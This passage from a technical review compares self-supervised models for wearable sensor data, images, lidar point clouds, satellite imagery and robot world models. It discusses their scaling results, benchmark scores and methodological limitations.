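| 50,000 | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.712 | 0.692 |
| 500,000 | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| 5 million | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.716 | 0.752 |

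The improvements of 0.09 in AUC and 31% in reconstruction error mentioned earlier come from the models trained on five million people. The largest model's average correlation was also 0.21 higher than the smallest model's. But the smallest model did not improve with a thousand times as much data, and the largest model did worst of all when trained on only 5,000 people. The table supports Narayanswamy and colleagues' conclusion that developers should increase model size and data together.

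They also write that their method has yet to saturate, but the bottom two rows fit that claim less well. Going from 500,000 people to five million raised the largest model's AUC by 0.006 and its average correlation from 0.608 to 0.612. Nearly all of the last improvement came from the larger network. The researchers didn't train a network of a billion parameters, which might make better use of data from five million people.

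With the full dataset, each doubling of parameters lowered the reconstruction error by about 6% between the two smallest models, 4% between the middle two and 2% between the two largest. The formula predicts a shrinking percentage as the error approaches the floor $c$, and some floor must exist because no model can predict when a wearer will get up to answer the door. Four model sizes are too few to estimate $c$ with any confidence. The AUC did not level off in the same way, so a model can apparently keep getting more useful while its reconstructions barely improve.

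*Inertia-1* seems at first to contradict this. Xu and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on movement data and found that increasing one model from 8 million to 101 million parameters, on the same data, hardly changed its linear-probe scores. After fine-tuning, the larger versions did slightly worse. Adding data worked better. When predicting osteoporosis and osteoarthritis, the researchers got a higher AUC as they increased the share of about 80,000 UK Biobank participants they used from 1% to 10% and then 100%, and when they used more of each person's week. Combining UK Biobank with NHANES, an American health survey, brought a further, modest gain.

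The two sets of results are more consistent than their summaries suggest. Xu and colleagues tested model size on NHANES data, which cover fewer than 15,000 people and about 2.5 million hours. SensorFM's 5,000-person dataset has about as many hours, and there too the 111-million-parameter model did worse than the 7-million-parameter one. A larger model seems to help only when there is more data than the smaller one can make use of.

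About 15.7 million of Inertia-1's 18.2 million hours of data are UK Biobank recordings that the researchers had only as five-second summaries of the overall size of the movement. Most of the rest are detailed three-axis signals, and the comparisons of training methods relied on those.

### One model for many tasks

SensorFM beat a model built on engineered features on 34 of the 35 tasks. The engineered features were 680 daily statistics, such as averages, variability and the strength of the 24-hour rhythm. The researchers compressed them to 50 numbers and fitted a linear model, as they did with the embeddings. Treating both inputs this way probably favours the embeddings, because SensorFM's network has already combined its inputs in complicated ways, while the daily statistics still need combining. An experienced analyst would normally combine them with something more flexible than a linear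 model.

A model given only a person's age, sex, body-mass index and race, with no sensor data, was harder to beat. SensorFM did better on only 24 of the 30 tasks in that comparison. Three of the close results were on tasks that involved predicting a heart-risk score, which doctors calculate partly from age and sex, so the demographic model already had some of the inputs. But demographics were also strong predictors of insulin resistance and diagnosed cardiovascular conditions, and SensorFM may need its largest version to do better on such tasks.

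This comparison matters because SensorFM's embeddings contain a lot of demographic information. A probe that appears to detect insulin resistance may partly be detecting age and weight. With very few labelled examples, the demographic model did better on many tasks, but SensorFM overtook it as the number of labels grew.

Google's researchers also had language-model agents write and test replacements for the linear probes. After about 30,000 experiments, the agents had improved on the probes in 28 of the 35 tasks. Most of their best solutions were still linear, and nearly all began by compressing the embeddings to 50 to 100 numbers. Having too few people with labelled data may therefore limit these predictions more than using a simple probe does.

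In another test, a language model wrote health summaries for 31 people, and four doctors rated them without knowing what information the model had received. Summaries that used SensorFM's predictions scored higher than those based only on demographics and ordinary wearable statistics. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of summaries that used the people's true results, but this is weak evidence that the predictions were as good as the true results, because the true results covered only metabolic health while the predictions also covered mood and sleep. The doctors also agreed no more than chance would predict on whether a summary was justifiable.

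*Inertia-1* is a more controlled test of what pretraining contributes. Xu and colleagues used one protocol to compare eight kinds of pretraining with two networks trained from scratch on each task's own labels. The tasks included recognising activities, predicting disease, and detecting freezing of gait, a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which a person briefly cannot step forward. The table gives AUCs multiplied by 100 for some of the most and least favourable cases. Each column shows the best model of its kind.

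| Task and dataset | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, linear probe | Pretrained, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing of gait (FoGTurning) | 63.6 | 91.6 | 98.2 |
| Activities (OPPORTUNITY) | 72.9 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| Freezing of gait (OdayFoG) | 80.5 | 83.2 | 86.0 |
| Activities (CAPTURE-24) | 92.9 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Activities (HAR70+) | 96.6 | 95.9 | 96.9 |

Pretraining made a large difference on FoGTurning and OPPORTUNITY. On CAPTURE-24 and HAR70+, a network trained from scratch narrowly beat every linear probe, and the fine-tuned pretrained models beat it by at most half a point. CAPTURE-24 has by far the most labelled examples of the activity datasets, which would explain why pretraining added so little there. But HAR70+ has about as many labelled examples as OPPORTUNITY, so the amount of labelled data doesn't explain why pretraining helped so much less on HAR70+.

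The best results also depended heavily on the pretraining objective. On OdayFoG, seven of the eight pretrained models did worse with linear probes than the better of the two networks trained from scratch. Yuan and colleagues' method, which trains a model to detect altered signals, had the best probe score on FoGTurning but the worst on Daphnet, another freezing dataset. It scored 71.4 on Daphnet, compared with 87.6 for a network trained from scratch.

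Xu and colleagues report that pretraining raised the AUC by an average of 4.0 points for recognising activities, 16.4 for freezing of gait and 19.7 for disease. These averages overstate the benefit, because they compare the best of eight pretraining methods on each task with the best of two networks trained from scratch, and a developer would have to choose a method before seeing the test scores. Still, PatchTST, a masked reconstruction model, beat both networks trained from scratch on eight of the ten activity datasets. The disease results are the least reliable. The test sets were small, the researchers inferred diabetes from insulin use and depression from antidepressant use, and one network trained from scratch scored 38 on the sleep task, well below the 50 expected from guessing.

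In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released more than 67 million hours of iPhone and Apple Watch data from 11,894 people, with 32 prediction tasks. They gave older methods a better chance by writing 495 features by hand and using them to train XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For comparison, they rebuilt Google's LSM-2 and an Apple model from published descriptions, since neither company had released its code or trained weights.

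They scored each model against a linear baseline that used basic wearable statistics together with age, sex and body-mass index. If $E_r$ is a model's error on task $r$ and $B_r$ is the baseline's, the skill score over $R$ tasks is

$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

A score of 0.165 means that the error is typically 16.5% lower than the baseline's, and a model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another scores zero. LSM-2 scored 16.5% and XGBoost 12.3%, with overlapping margins of error. LSM-2 was well ahead on vital signs and blood tests (27.0% to 16.8%) and on sleep and lifestyle (14.0% to 6.2%), but XGBoost was ahead on demographic traits. Two general time-series models, not designed for wearables, did slightly worse than the linear baseline.

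No model beat the linear baseline on medical conditions. LSM-2 scored −1.3% and XGBoost −1.8%. The baseline had an advantage because it alone received people's age, sex and body-mass index. Still, any clinic already has this information, and the result is consistent with SensorFM's six failures to beat demographics alone.

XGBoost came close to the best pretrained model, but Schuetz and colleagues had data from only about 12,000 people, half of whom contributed less than a week. SensorFM's results suggest that a large network needs far more. Google had that much data but did not test SensorFM against boosted trees. The size of the pretrained models' advantage will remain uncertain until someone compares a model trained at Google's scale with features tuned as carefully as those in OpenMHC.

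On this evidence, a "general" wearable model is one whose embeddings are a good starting point for many tasks. This is useful because a developer can fit a new probe in minutes instead of designing hundreds of features. But the model may not be the best choice for a particular task, and it may add little to a short questionnaire when the task is to identify people with a diagnosed disease.

Pretrained models have a clearer advantage in filling gaps, though not for every measure. Schuetz and colleagues found that, compared with repeating the last reading, LSM-2 lowered the error by 61% and drawing a straight line across the gap lowered it by 21%. For activity measures such as steps, however, always guessing the most common value beat LSM-2, because people take no steps in most minutes. Narayanswamy and colleagues report that SensorFM recovered a day's step count with 99.7% accuracy after they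 removed an hour of data. An hour is about 4% of a day, so ignoring the gap would still leave roughly 96% of the steps on average.

### How much detail the input needs

In 2025, Erturk and colleagues at Apple argued for using summaries. They trained a model on hourly values from about 162,000 people and reported that it improves predictions about health. The model embeds a week of data at a time, which is 4,536 numbers for 27 hourly measures. That is only two and a half times as many as Inertia-1's models receive for 30 seconds of wrist movement. Some conditions may affect how far a person walks each day or how regular their routine is, and 30 seconds of movement cannot show either, however finely a sensor records it.

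Hourly summaries may discard too much detail, though. When Schuetz and colleagues retrained LSM-2 on hourly instead of minute-by-minute data, using the same participants as for their rebuilt version of the Apple model, its skill score fell from 16.6% to 4.5%. The rebuilt Apple model scored 5.3%. That score doesn't show how well Apple's original would perform, because the original trained on about 40 times as many hours. The rebuilt model also needed weeks with enough wear time, so in 62.7% of cases the researchers had to use the linear baseline's prediction instead.

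Neither result compares summaries with waveforms, because minute-by-minute values are summaries too. *Inertia-1* comes closer to that comparison by testing different sampling rates. With a model that predicts the next patch of signal, the AUC for detecting antidepressant use was 58 at one reading a second, 73 at five and 81 at twenty. The same model's activity recognition declined much less, still scoring 98.5 at one reading a second on WEAR, a dataset of sports exercises. Surprisingly, detecting antidepressant use required finer detail than recognizing exercises. But Xu and colleagues lowered the sampling rate without lengthening the window, so their experiment does not test the trade-off Apple's researchers made, in which a model gives up detail to cover a longer period.

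Keeping all three axes of an accelerometer helped more reliably. The same next-patch model did better with three axes than with only the overall size of the acceleration on 15 of 18 tasks. On CAPTURE-24, its AUC was 93.1 with three axes and 62.9 without them. Something other than the loss of direction probably went wrong on that dataset, because lengthening the window from 30 to 60 seconds also cut the score to 53.8. On the sleep task, one of the exceptions, the model scored 72.7 with the overall size and 61.7 with three axes.

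### From wrist to shin, and from one watch to another

Most large collections of movement data come from wrists, while clinics and sports scientists also put sensors on chests, thighs and ankles. Xu and colleagues pretrained their models on wrist data alone, then tested them on datasets from other parts of the body. The most striking gain was on FoGTurning, which used shin sensors. A linear probe on a pretrained model scored 91.6, against 63.6 for the better network trained from scratch on the shin data. On Daphnet, with sensors on the hip, leg and ankle, the best probe gained 7.4 points over training from scratch. The gains were close to zero on two activity datasets with sensors on the chest and leg, where every approach's best score was already above 95.

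These results support a useful but limited kind of transfer. The embedding carried over to new sensor positions, presumably because rhythm, impact and stillness look similar enough in different places for a network to represent them with the same numbers. But in every case, the researchers trained a new probe on labelled data from the new position. They did not show that a walking detector that worked at the wrist would still work at the ankle.

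Adding sensors at more body positions also helped. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the wrist-trained model for each position and joined the embeddings. They then compressed these to a map for plotting and measured how often a recording's nearest neighbours showed the same activity. The share was 67% with one sensor, 81% with several body positions and 66% when they instead added other kinds of sensor, such as gyroscopes. A sensor on the ankle apparently provides information about movement that a second kind of sensor on the wrist does not.

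There is much less evidence about how well models work on new devices. SensorFM was trained on varied data from Fitbit and Pixel devices released between 2012 and 2024, but the people in its health tests were Fitbit users too. Its developers write that transfer to other manufacturers' devices "is not guaranteed" and would probably require adaptation. OpenMHC covers 92 phone and watch models, all of which report their data through Apple's HealthKit software. Schuetz and colleagues did not test whether their models use device generation as a shortcut. If people with newer watches tend to be healthier, for instance, a model could score well by detecting which watch a person wears.

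Summaries may make this problem worse. Accelerometers from different manufacturers measure the same physical quantity, even if their range and noise differ. But Google's own algorithms calculate some of SensorFM's inputs, and another company's watch would supply different measures or calculate them differently. A developer who wanted to use SensorFM with an Apple Watch would first have to reproduce those inputs. The OpenMHC data at least let outside researchers pretrain a model on data from Apple devices and test it on Fitbit recordings, the kind of experiment that Schuetz and colleagues list as future work.

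## What models learn from lidar and cameras about a scene

Image models are the best test of how much a network can learn about a scene without labels, because developers can collect billions of photographs. Lidar data is scarcer. A problem specific to lidar is that a model can satisfy its training objective using little more than the height of each point.

### Images without captions

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters, which researchers at Meta trained by self-distillation, without captions. They started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and used an older model's embeddings to select a varied 1.7 billion. They then added pictures resembling those in standard research datasets, and some of the datasets themselves. A tenth of the training batches came from ImageNet, which people had assembled and sorted by object.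 The training ignored ImageNet's labels, but human choices still shaped which pictures were used. In shorter trial runs, the selection made a large difference on some tasks. The score for recognising plant and animal species was 70.1 with the unselected pool and 87.0 with the final mixture.

DINOv3 divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gives each square an embedding of 4,096 numbers. From each embedding, a linear probe can predict a label such as "road" (semantic segmentation) or a distance from the camera. A single photograph contains no measurement of distance, so the probe can succeed only if the embeddings already combine cues such as perspective and apparent size.

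The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{correctly labelled}}{\text{truly in the class} + \text{labelled as the class} - \text{correctly labelled}}$$

If 100 pixels show a pedestrian and a model labels 90 pixels "pedestrian", 70 of them correctly, the IoU is 70 out of 120, or 58%. Averaging the IoU over all classes gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

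The table shows linear-probe results from Siméoni and colleagues, with the models left unchanged. ADE20k contains everyday scenes, NYUv2 indoor scenes and KITTI street scenes. Depth errors are in metres, and lower is better. *DINOv2* (2023) introduced DINOv3's predecessor, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

| Model | Captions in training | Segmentation, ADE20k (mIoU) | Depth error, NYUv2 | Depth error, KITTI |
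|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | No | 55.9 | 0.309 | 2.346 |
| DINOv2 | No | 49.5 | 0.372 | 2.624 |
| Web-DINO | No | 42.7 | 0.466 | 3.158 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 42.7 | 0.494 | 3.273 |
| PEcore | Yes | 38.9 | 0.590 | 4.119 |

A more elaborate predictor on top of the unchanged DINOv3 reaches 63.0 on ADE20k, and the linear probe already achieves most of that score. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports that simply transferring DINOv3 to relative depth beats the specialised Depth Anything models. Relative depth means which things are nearer, not how many metres away they are. The Depth Anything models build on earlier DINO weights.

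The models in the table differ in size and training data as well as in their use of captions, so the table alone doesn't show that captions do harm. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3 and also trained without captions, yet it only ties with SigLIP 2 on segmentation. Most of DINOv3's lead must therefore come from something other than the absence of captions. Two possible explanations are the selection of pictures and a repair that Siméoni and colleagues made late in training.

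They had noticed that long training kept improving the model's ability to name the main object in a picture, while segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. The embeddings of individual squares were becoming more like the embedding of the whole picture, and so less informative about their own location. The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the current model with an earlier copy of itself:

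$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ is the current embedding of one square, scaled to length one, and $X_G$ holds the earlier copy's embeddings. Each product contains the similarity of every pair of squares. The embeddings can therefore keep changing, as long as squares that used to resemble each other still do. In the best setting, this raised the ADE20k score from 50.3 to 55.7 and barely changed accuracy on ImageNet, so a developer could not have found the problem from the ImageNet score alone.

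### Whether captions are necessary

Captions could still matter for tasks that involve language. CLIP, the standard caption-based method, trains a model to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and most systems that answer questions about pictures have used vision models trained this way. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the captions or the training data gave CLIP its advantage. They trained CLIP models on two billion captioned web pictures and Web-DINO models on the same pictures without captions, in five sizes from one to seven billion parameters.

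They then connected each vision model, unchanged, to the same language model (Llama-3 8B) and trained each combination to answer questions about pictures. They tested the combinations on 16 benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: general questions, knowledge, reading text and charts, and visual details such as spatial relations.

At two billion parameters, CLIP scored 53.0 on average and Web-DINO 50.8. But CLIP largely stopped improving beyond three billion parameters, while Web-DINO kept improving and overtook it at five billion. CLIP's early lead came mostly from text and charts, where it scored 36.1 and Web-DINO 26.8. The researchers also trained the two-billion-parameter Web-DINO only on pictures of charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. Its score for text and charts rose to 40.4 and its average to 53.7, although it got slightly worse at general questions.

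Web-DINO's results are good evidence that a vision model doesn't need captions to become useful to a language model. They don't show that language is unnecessary altogether, because web pictures are full of signs and labels, the researchers used a language-trained model to find the charts, and Llama had learned from text before it received any embeddings. Unlike CLIP, Web-DINO cannot sort pictures into categories that a user types in unless someone trains a text network to go with it.

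The claim of parity also depends on image resolution. At 224 pixels, the best Web-DINO model averaged 55.2, close to the 56.3 of SigLIP 2, which had seen more than five times as many examples. At around 380 pixels, Web-DINO scored 57.4 and SigLIP 2 scored 62.0. At 518 pixels, Web-DINO reached 59.9, still below SigLIP 2's score at around 380.

### Why lidar is harder

A lidar scan of a street can contain more than 100,000 points, and a scanner typically produces ten scans a second. To label a scan, an annotator has to rotate the point cloud on a screen and decide where a hedge ends and a parked car begins, often from only a few dozen points. Simulation avoids this work because every surface is already labeled in the software, but simulated scenes may not resemble real ones.

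The points also thin out with distance, because a scanner sends its pulses at fixed angles. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, they land 3.5 centimetres apart on a wall 10 metres away and 17.5 centimetres apart on a wall at 50 metres. The gap grows fivefold both horizontally and vertically, so a square metre of wall gets 25 times fewer points, about 33 instead of 820. Points on a flat road thin out faster still, because distant pulses also strike the ground at a shallower angle. Their density falls with roughly the cube of distance, so there are about 125 times fewer at 50 metres than at 10.

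Like lidar, a camera captures distant objects in less detail, but its pixels always form the same regular grid. A network for point clouds has to use the positions of the points to work out which ones are neighbours.

### The geometric shortcut

Earlier self-supervised models for point clouds had learned surprisingly little. *Sonata* (Wu, DeTone and colleagues, 2025) tested them on ScanNet, a dataset of scanned rooms. A linear probe on the best earlier model scored an mIoU of 21.8, compared with 77.6 for a network trained on labels. Embeddings from DINOv2, which had never processed a point cloud, scored 63.1 when projected from photographs onto the points.

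Wu and colleagues blame what they call the geometric shortcut. When a developer hides the colour and other features of some points in a point cloud, the network still needs their coordinates, which reveal the shape of the surface. Hiding squares of a photograph leaves only their positions in the grid.

A model may be trained to give a point the same embedding in two altered copies of a room. If the alterations leave heights roughly as they were, an embedding that records only height will match well. Height also varies from point to point, so the usual safeguards against collapse might not detect this shortcut. The model can then reach a low loss without learning to distinguish a table from a bed. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the loss of such models fell suspiciously fast early in training. The researchers then picked a point on the arm of a sofa and looked for points with similar embeddings.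 In one earlier model, these points were at the same height, and in another they were on surfaces facing the same way. In Sonata, the researchers' own model, they were on the arms of sofas.

The most effective remedy was to remove part of the network. Networks for point clouds usually have an encoder that merges points into ever coarser groups and a decoder that restores the original detail. Restoring the detail brings the exact positions back in. When Wu and colleagues dropped the decoder and applied the objective to the coarse groups, the probe's score rose from 20.7 to 60.4. They made several smaller changes too:

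- They shifted all points randomly by about 5 millimetres, and moved hidden points by about a further centimetre, so that the exact positions were less reliable.
- They made the task harder in stages. Training began with 30% of the points hidden in patches 10 centimetres wide and soon reached 70% in patches of 40 centimetres. The idea was that the model would come to rely on colour and other features before the task became hard enough to make the shortcut attractive.
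- They copied coarse embeddings part of the way back to finer groups. This restored useful detail but also some of the risk, so they tested how far to go.

With a larger network and a record 140,000 scenes, the score reached 72.5. About 87% of the scenes were simulated, so fewer than 18,000 were real.

Fine-tuning Sonata on all of ScanNet's labels gave 79.4, only about two points more than training from scratch. With labels for 1% of the scenes, fine-tuning gave 45.3, compared with 25.8 from scratch. As with wearables, pretraining helped most when labels were scarce.

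### What lidar models borrow from images

ScanNet's rooms were scanned with cameras that also record depth, so their points are dense and coloured. Outdoor lidar is sparser, and *Vernata* (Lemke, Liniger and colleagues, 2026) adapts Sonata to it with three additions.

To deal with density, Lemke and colleagues remove up to half of the points from the scan they give the student network, which must match the teacher's embeddings of the full scan. They also change how the categories are balanced. Sonata avoids collapse by spreading each batch of points over many categories, which works best with large batches. Wu and colleagues had 32 processors for this, but Lemke and colleagues had four, so they kept up to 100,000 scores from earlier batches and balanced the categories over those as well.

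The third addition copies features from DINOv2, an image model. The researchers know the camera's position and direction, so they can find the spot in the photograph that corresponds to each lidar point. They then train the point's embedding to match DINOv2's embedding at that spot.

The table gives mIoU from linear probes, except in the last row. Waymo's data come from real streets, while TartanGround simulates the surroundings of a ground robot.

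| Training | TartanGround | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sonata, trained on indoor scenes only | 48.7 | 43.7 |
| Sonata, adapted to each dataset | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| Adapted, with thinned scans and stored scores | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| Adapted, with copied image features | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| Vernata (all three additions) | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Network trained from scratch on labels | 56.2 | 68.3 |

Copying image features alone accounts for 6.7 of the 7.3 points Vernata gained over the adapted baseline on Waymo. The other two additions contributed only 0.6 once the features were in place. Copying helped less on TartanGround, perhaps because DINOv2 was trained on real photographs and TartanGround's images are synthetic.

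A network trained on labels reached 68.3 on Waymo from lidar point clouds (last row of the table), so the point clouds contain a good deal of information about what things are that the self-supervised models failed to make accessible to a linear probe. Part of the gap comes from the probe, since the supervised network adjusted all its weights and had a decoder with 7.5 million parameters, while the probes had at most 37,000.

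Colour alone does not explain the advantage photographs gave. When Lemke and colleagues trained versions without copied features, a model using only coordinates scored 50.2 on Waymo, and one that also received colours and surface directions scored 51.8. The copied features probably helped because DINOv2 had already learned from 142 million pictures. A fairer test of lidar alone would need a comparable amount of lidar data.

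The lidar-only baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, because it started from a model trained on indoor rooms and received a fairly short additional training run. Wu and colleagues had trained a version of Sonata on three outdoor datasets, and their linear probe scored 60.5 on Waymo, higher than Vernata. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Lemke and colleagues tested a smaller area on a coarser grid. Still, the baseline's 51.8 is best read as a measure of what this particular model learned from lidar with this amount of training.

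The evidence that each sensor adds something is clearer indoors. *Concerto* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) joined DINOv2's embeddings to Sonata's and scored 75.9 on ScanNet, compared with 63.1 for DINOv2 alone and 72.5 for Sonata alone. The benefit was larger on a version with 200 kinds of object, where the combination scored 36.7 and Sonata 29.3. This may be because finer categories depend on texture, even if shape is enough to identify a chair.

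Concerto is a point-cloud model that also learns to predict DINOv2's embeddings. For each square of a photograph, it averages the embeddings of the points in it and compares the average with the square's image embedding. Concerto scored 77.3 with a linear probe, almost as high as the network that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch on labels. It also beat the joined embeddings, so it must have learned more than a copy of the image features.

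After such training, the point-cloud model no longer needs the image model. This could help a robot that has lidar but no suitable cameras, or whose cameras work poorly at night. But Lemke and colleagues left out the copied features when they tested models on coordinates alone, so they didn't measure how well a coordinates-only model works with those features.

Lemke and colleagues found that Vernata's embeddings still differ between two points on the same kind of ground when one is near the robot and the other is far away. Thinning the scans in training reduced the difference, but the difference remained clearly visible. A probe that had learned "path" mainly from nearby points could therefore miss the path further ahead. The version trained with copied features alone scored 56.5 on Waymo overall and 50.7 on points more than 20 metres away, though distant objects would be harder to identify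 in any case.

The tests covered only a 50-by-50-metre square around the sensor, reaching 25 metres ahead. A car at motorway speed travels that far in less than a second, so these results give little evidence of how well Vernata would recognise things at the distances a fast car needs. Vernata also processes each scan separately, unlike models that forecast future scans from past ones.

Overall accuracy can hide such weaknesses. Vernata labelled 91.5% of the Waymo points correctly, but its mIoU was only 57.1, presumably because a few easy classes, such as road, make up most of the points.

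### Satellite pictures and the limits of scale

With more lidar data, models might rely less on images, but current lidar collections are too small to tell. Satellites already supply enormous numbers of images from similar instruments, which developers can use to test whether data or model size limits performance.

*Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (Wickrema, Mace and colleagues, 2025) used more than a million satellite images assembled at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The images contain over a quadrillion pixels, each covering 0.3 to 1.2 metres of ground. The researchers trained masked reconstruction models on subsets of different sizes. They used a network of 1.8 billion parameters, which they expected to be large enough for any subset. The loss fell in proportion to $N^{-0.03}$, where $N$ is the number of images. At that rate, doubling the data lowers the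 loss by about 2%, and lowering it by 10% takes about 34 times as much data.

The evidence for this curve is weaker than it first appears. The researchers excluded three of the six training runs because they got stuck early at a high loss. The remaining three points fit a straight line well on logarithmic axes ($R^2 = 0.94$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but so would almost any three points on a gentle slope. With all six runs, $R^2$ is 0.18. The paper also gives the size of the largest subset as 100,000 images in one place and a million in another.

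When Wickrema and colleagues instead kept the data fixed and varied the network's size from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the loss hardly changed. They conclude that data is the limiting factor, but acknowledge that the larger networks may instead have needed longer training, since all the networks trained for the same number of steps.

Other results make their conclusion more plausible. Fan and colleagues found that Web-DINO improved with size when trained on two billion varied web pictures, but not when trained on ImageNet alone. SensorFM's largest version likewise beat the smaller ones only when trained on data from many more people.

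Extra satellite images may add little because so many of them show similar fields, roofs and stretches of sea. Wickrema and colleagues recommend collecting more varied images and adding other instruments, such as radar, rather than buying more of the same. The advice is sensible, but their experiments don't test it, since they balanced every subset by location, season and land cover. They also measured only the pretraining loss on held-out images, not performance on practical tasks. A 2% fall in that loss might make no difference to someone mapping crops, or it might come from small objects that earlier models had missed.

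## Predicting what the sensors will record next

A world model predicts what will happen next, whereas most of the models described so far turn a recording into an embedding of what was happening at the time. Many world models also take an action as input, so a robot's software can compare the likely results of several movements before choosing one.

### Choosing actions by predicting their results

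Suppose a robot arm has to move its gripper to a cup, and an operator has supplied a photograph of the gripper in the right place. Planning then works like this:

1. An encoder turns the current camera picture into an embedding $z_t$ and the goal photograph into an embedding $z_g$.
2. The software proposes an action, such as moving the gripper 5 centimetres to the left.
3. The world model predicts the embedding of the picture that the camera would take after that action.
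4. To look further ahead, the software feeds the prediction back into the model with a second action, then a third, up to a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon.
5. The software measures how far the last prediction is from the goal.

It does this for many sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted embedding lies closest to the goal's:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert P(z_t, a_{1:H}) - z_g \rVert_1$$

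Here $P$ is the world model applied $H$ times, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two embeddings. The robot usually carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again, which keeps small prediction errors from building up.

Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The goal's embedding is (4, 1), and the software is considering three actions.

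| Action | Predicted embedding | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (2.0, 1.2) | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |
| Forward | (3.1, 0.6) | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
| Up | (1.4, 2.5) | 2.6 + 1.5 = 4.1 |

With a horizon of one step, the robot moves forward. But if a kettle stands in front of the cup, a second step after "forward" might get no closer than 1.2 to the goal, while "up" followed by "forward" might end 0.3 away. With a horizon of two steps, the software would choose "up", which looked worst after one step. Longer horizons take more computation, though, since three possible actions at each of ten steps make 59,049 sequences. The predictions also get less accurate with every step.

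A real arm can move by any amount in any direction, so the software can't list every action. A common solution is the cross-entropy method. The software draws random actions from a bell curve, keeps those with the best scores, centres a new bell curve on them, and repeats this several times.

This assumes that two embeddings are close when the situations are similar in the ways that matter. If the encoder dropped the information about whether the gripper was holding the cup, a plan that let the cup fall would score as well as one that kept hold of it.

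### From internet video to robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, tested this approach on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million photographs, using the JEPA objective of predicting the embeddings of hidden parts. They selected YouTube scenes that resembled the training videos of several research datasets, so some of the tests below use material fairly similar to the encoder's training data.

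The encoder learned a good deal about motion. Something-Something v2 is a set of short clips of people handling objects, where the label depends more on the movement than on the object. A small network trained on top of the unchanged encoder labelled 75.3% of the clips correctly. DINOv2, which processes each picture separately, reached 50.7% in the same test, although it was slightly ahead on ImageNet photographs (86.1% to 84.6%). The researchers also tested whether the model could help predict, from kitchen videos, which of 3,568 possible actions a cook would take one second later. A higher-resolution version included the right action in its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

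Internet video doesn't record what actions a robot would have to take, so the researchers added a second stage of training. They used less than 62 hours of video from DROID, a public dataset in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. Each frame comes with seven numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the gripper, and the researchers defined an action as the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters. The training clips had no task labels and included failed attempts. The researchers called the resulting model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

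Assran and colleagues then tested it on arms of the same type in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. For comparison, they fine-tuned Octo, a robot model that outputs actions directly, to copy the actions in DROID. The table shows success rates over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
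| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but a few details make them look less general. The robot picked up and placed the box in 13 of 20 trials but grasped it in only 5 of 20 grasping trials, even though placing the box also requires grasping it. Different goal pictures and starting positions may explain this, or the rates may be noisy. In the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also supplied two intermediate pictures (the object in the gripper, then the object near its destination), and the software switched between goals on a fixed schedule.

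The camera's position also mattered, because the model has to work out from the picture which way "left" is for the robot, and the robot's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well throughout. In one check, the correct move was 10 centimetres, and the best-scoring move was in the right direction but only about half as long. Planning again after every action makes such an error much less harmful.

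Meta's successor to this model appeared in October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, combined 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. They contain 6,692 hours of recorded actions, more than a hundred times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC had. The researchers trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on top of one unchanged encoder, an updated version called V-JEPA 2.1. (With the original V-JEPA 2 encoder, larger predictors did not improve reliably.) They found that the prediction error $L$ on unfamiliar scenes follows a curve in the amount of training computation $C$:

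$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

As in the scaling law for wearable models, the error approaches a floor, here called $E$. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which were around 0.2, to within about 0.001. This is a weaker test than it seems, because Zholus and colleagues chose, from four formulas, the one that best predicted those same two models. The largest models were already close to $E$, so more computation would bring little improvement with the present data and training method.

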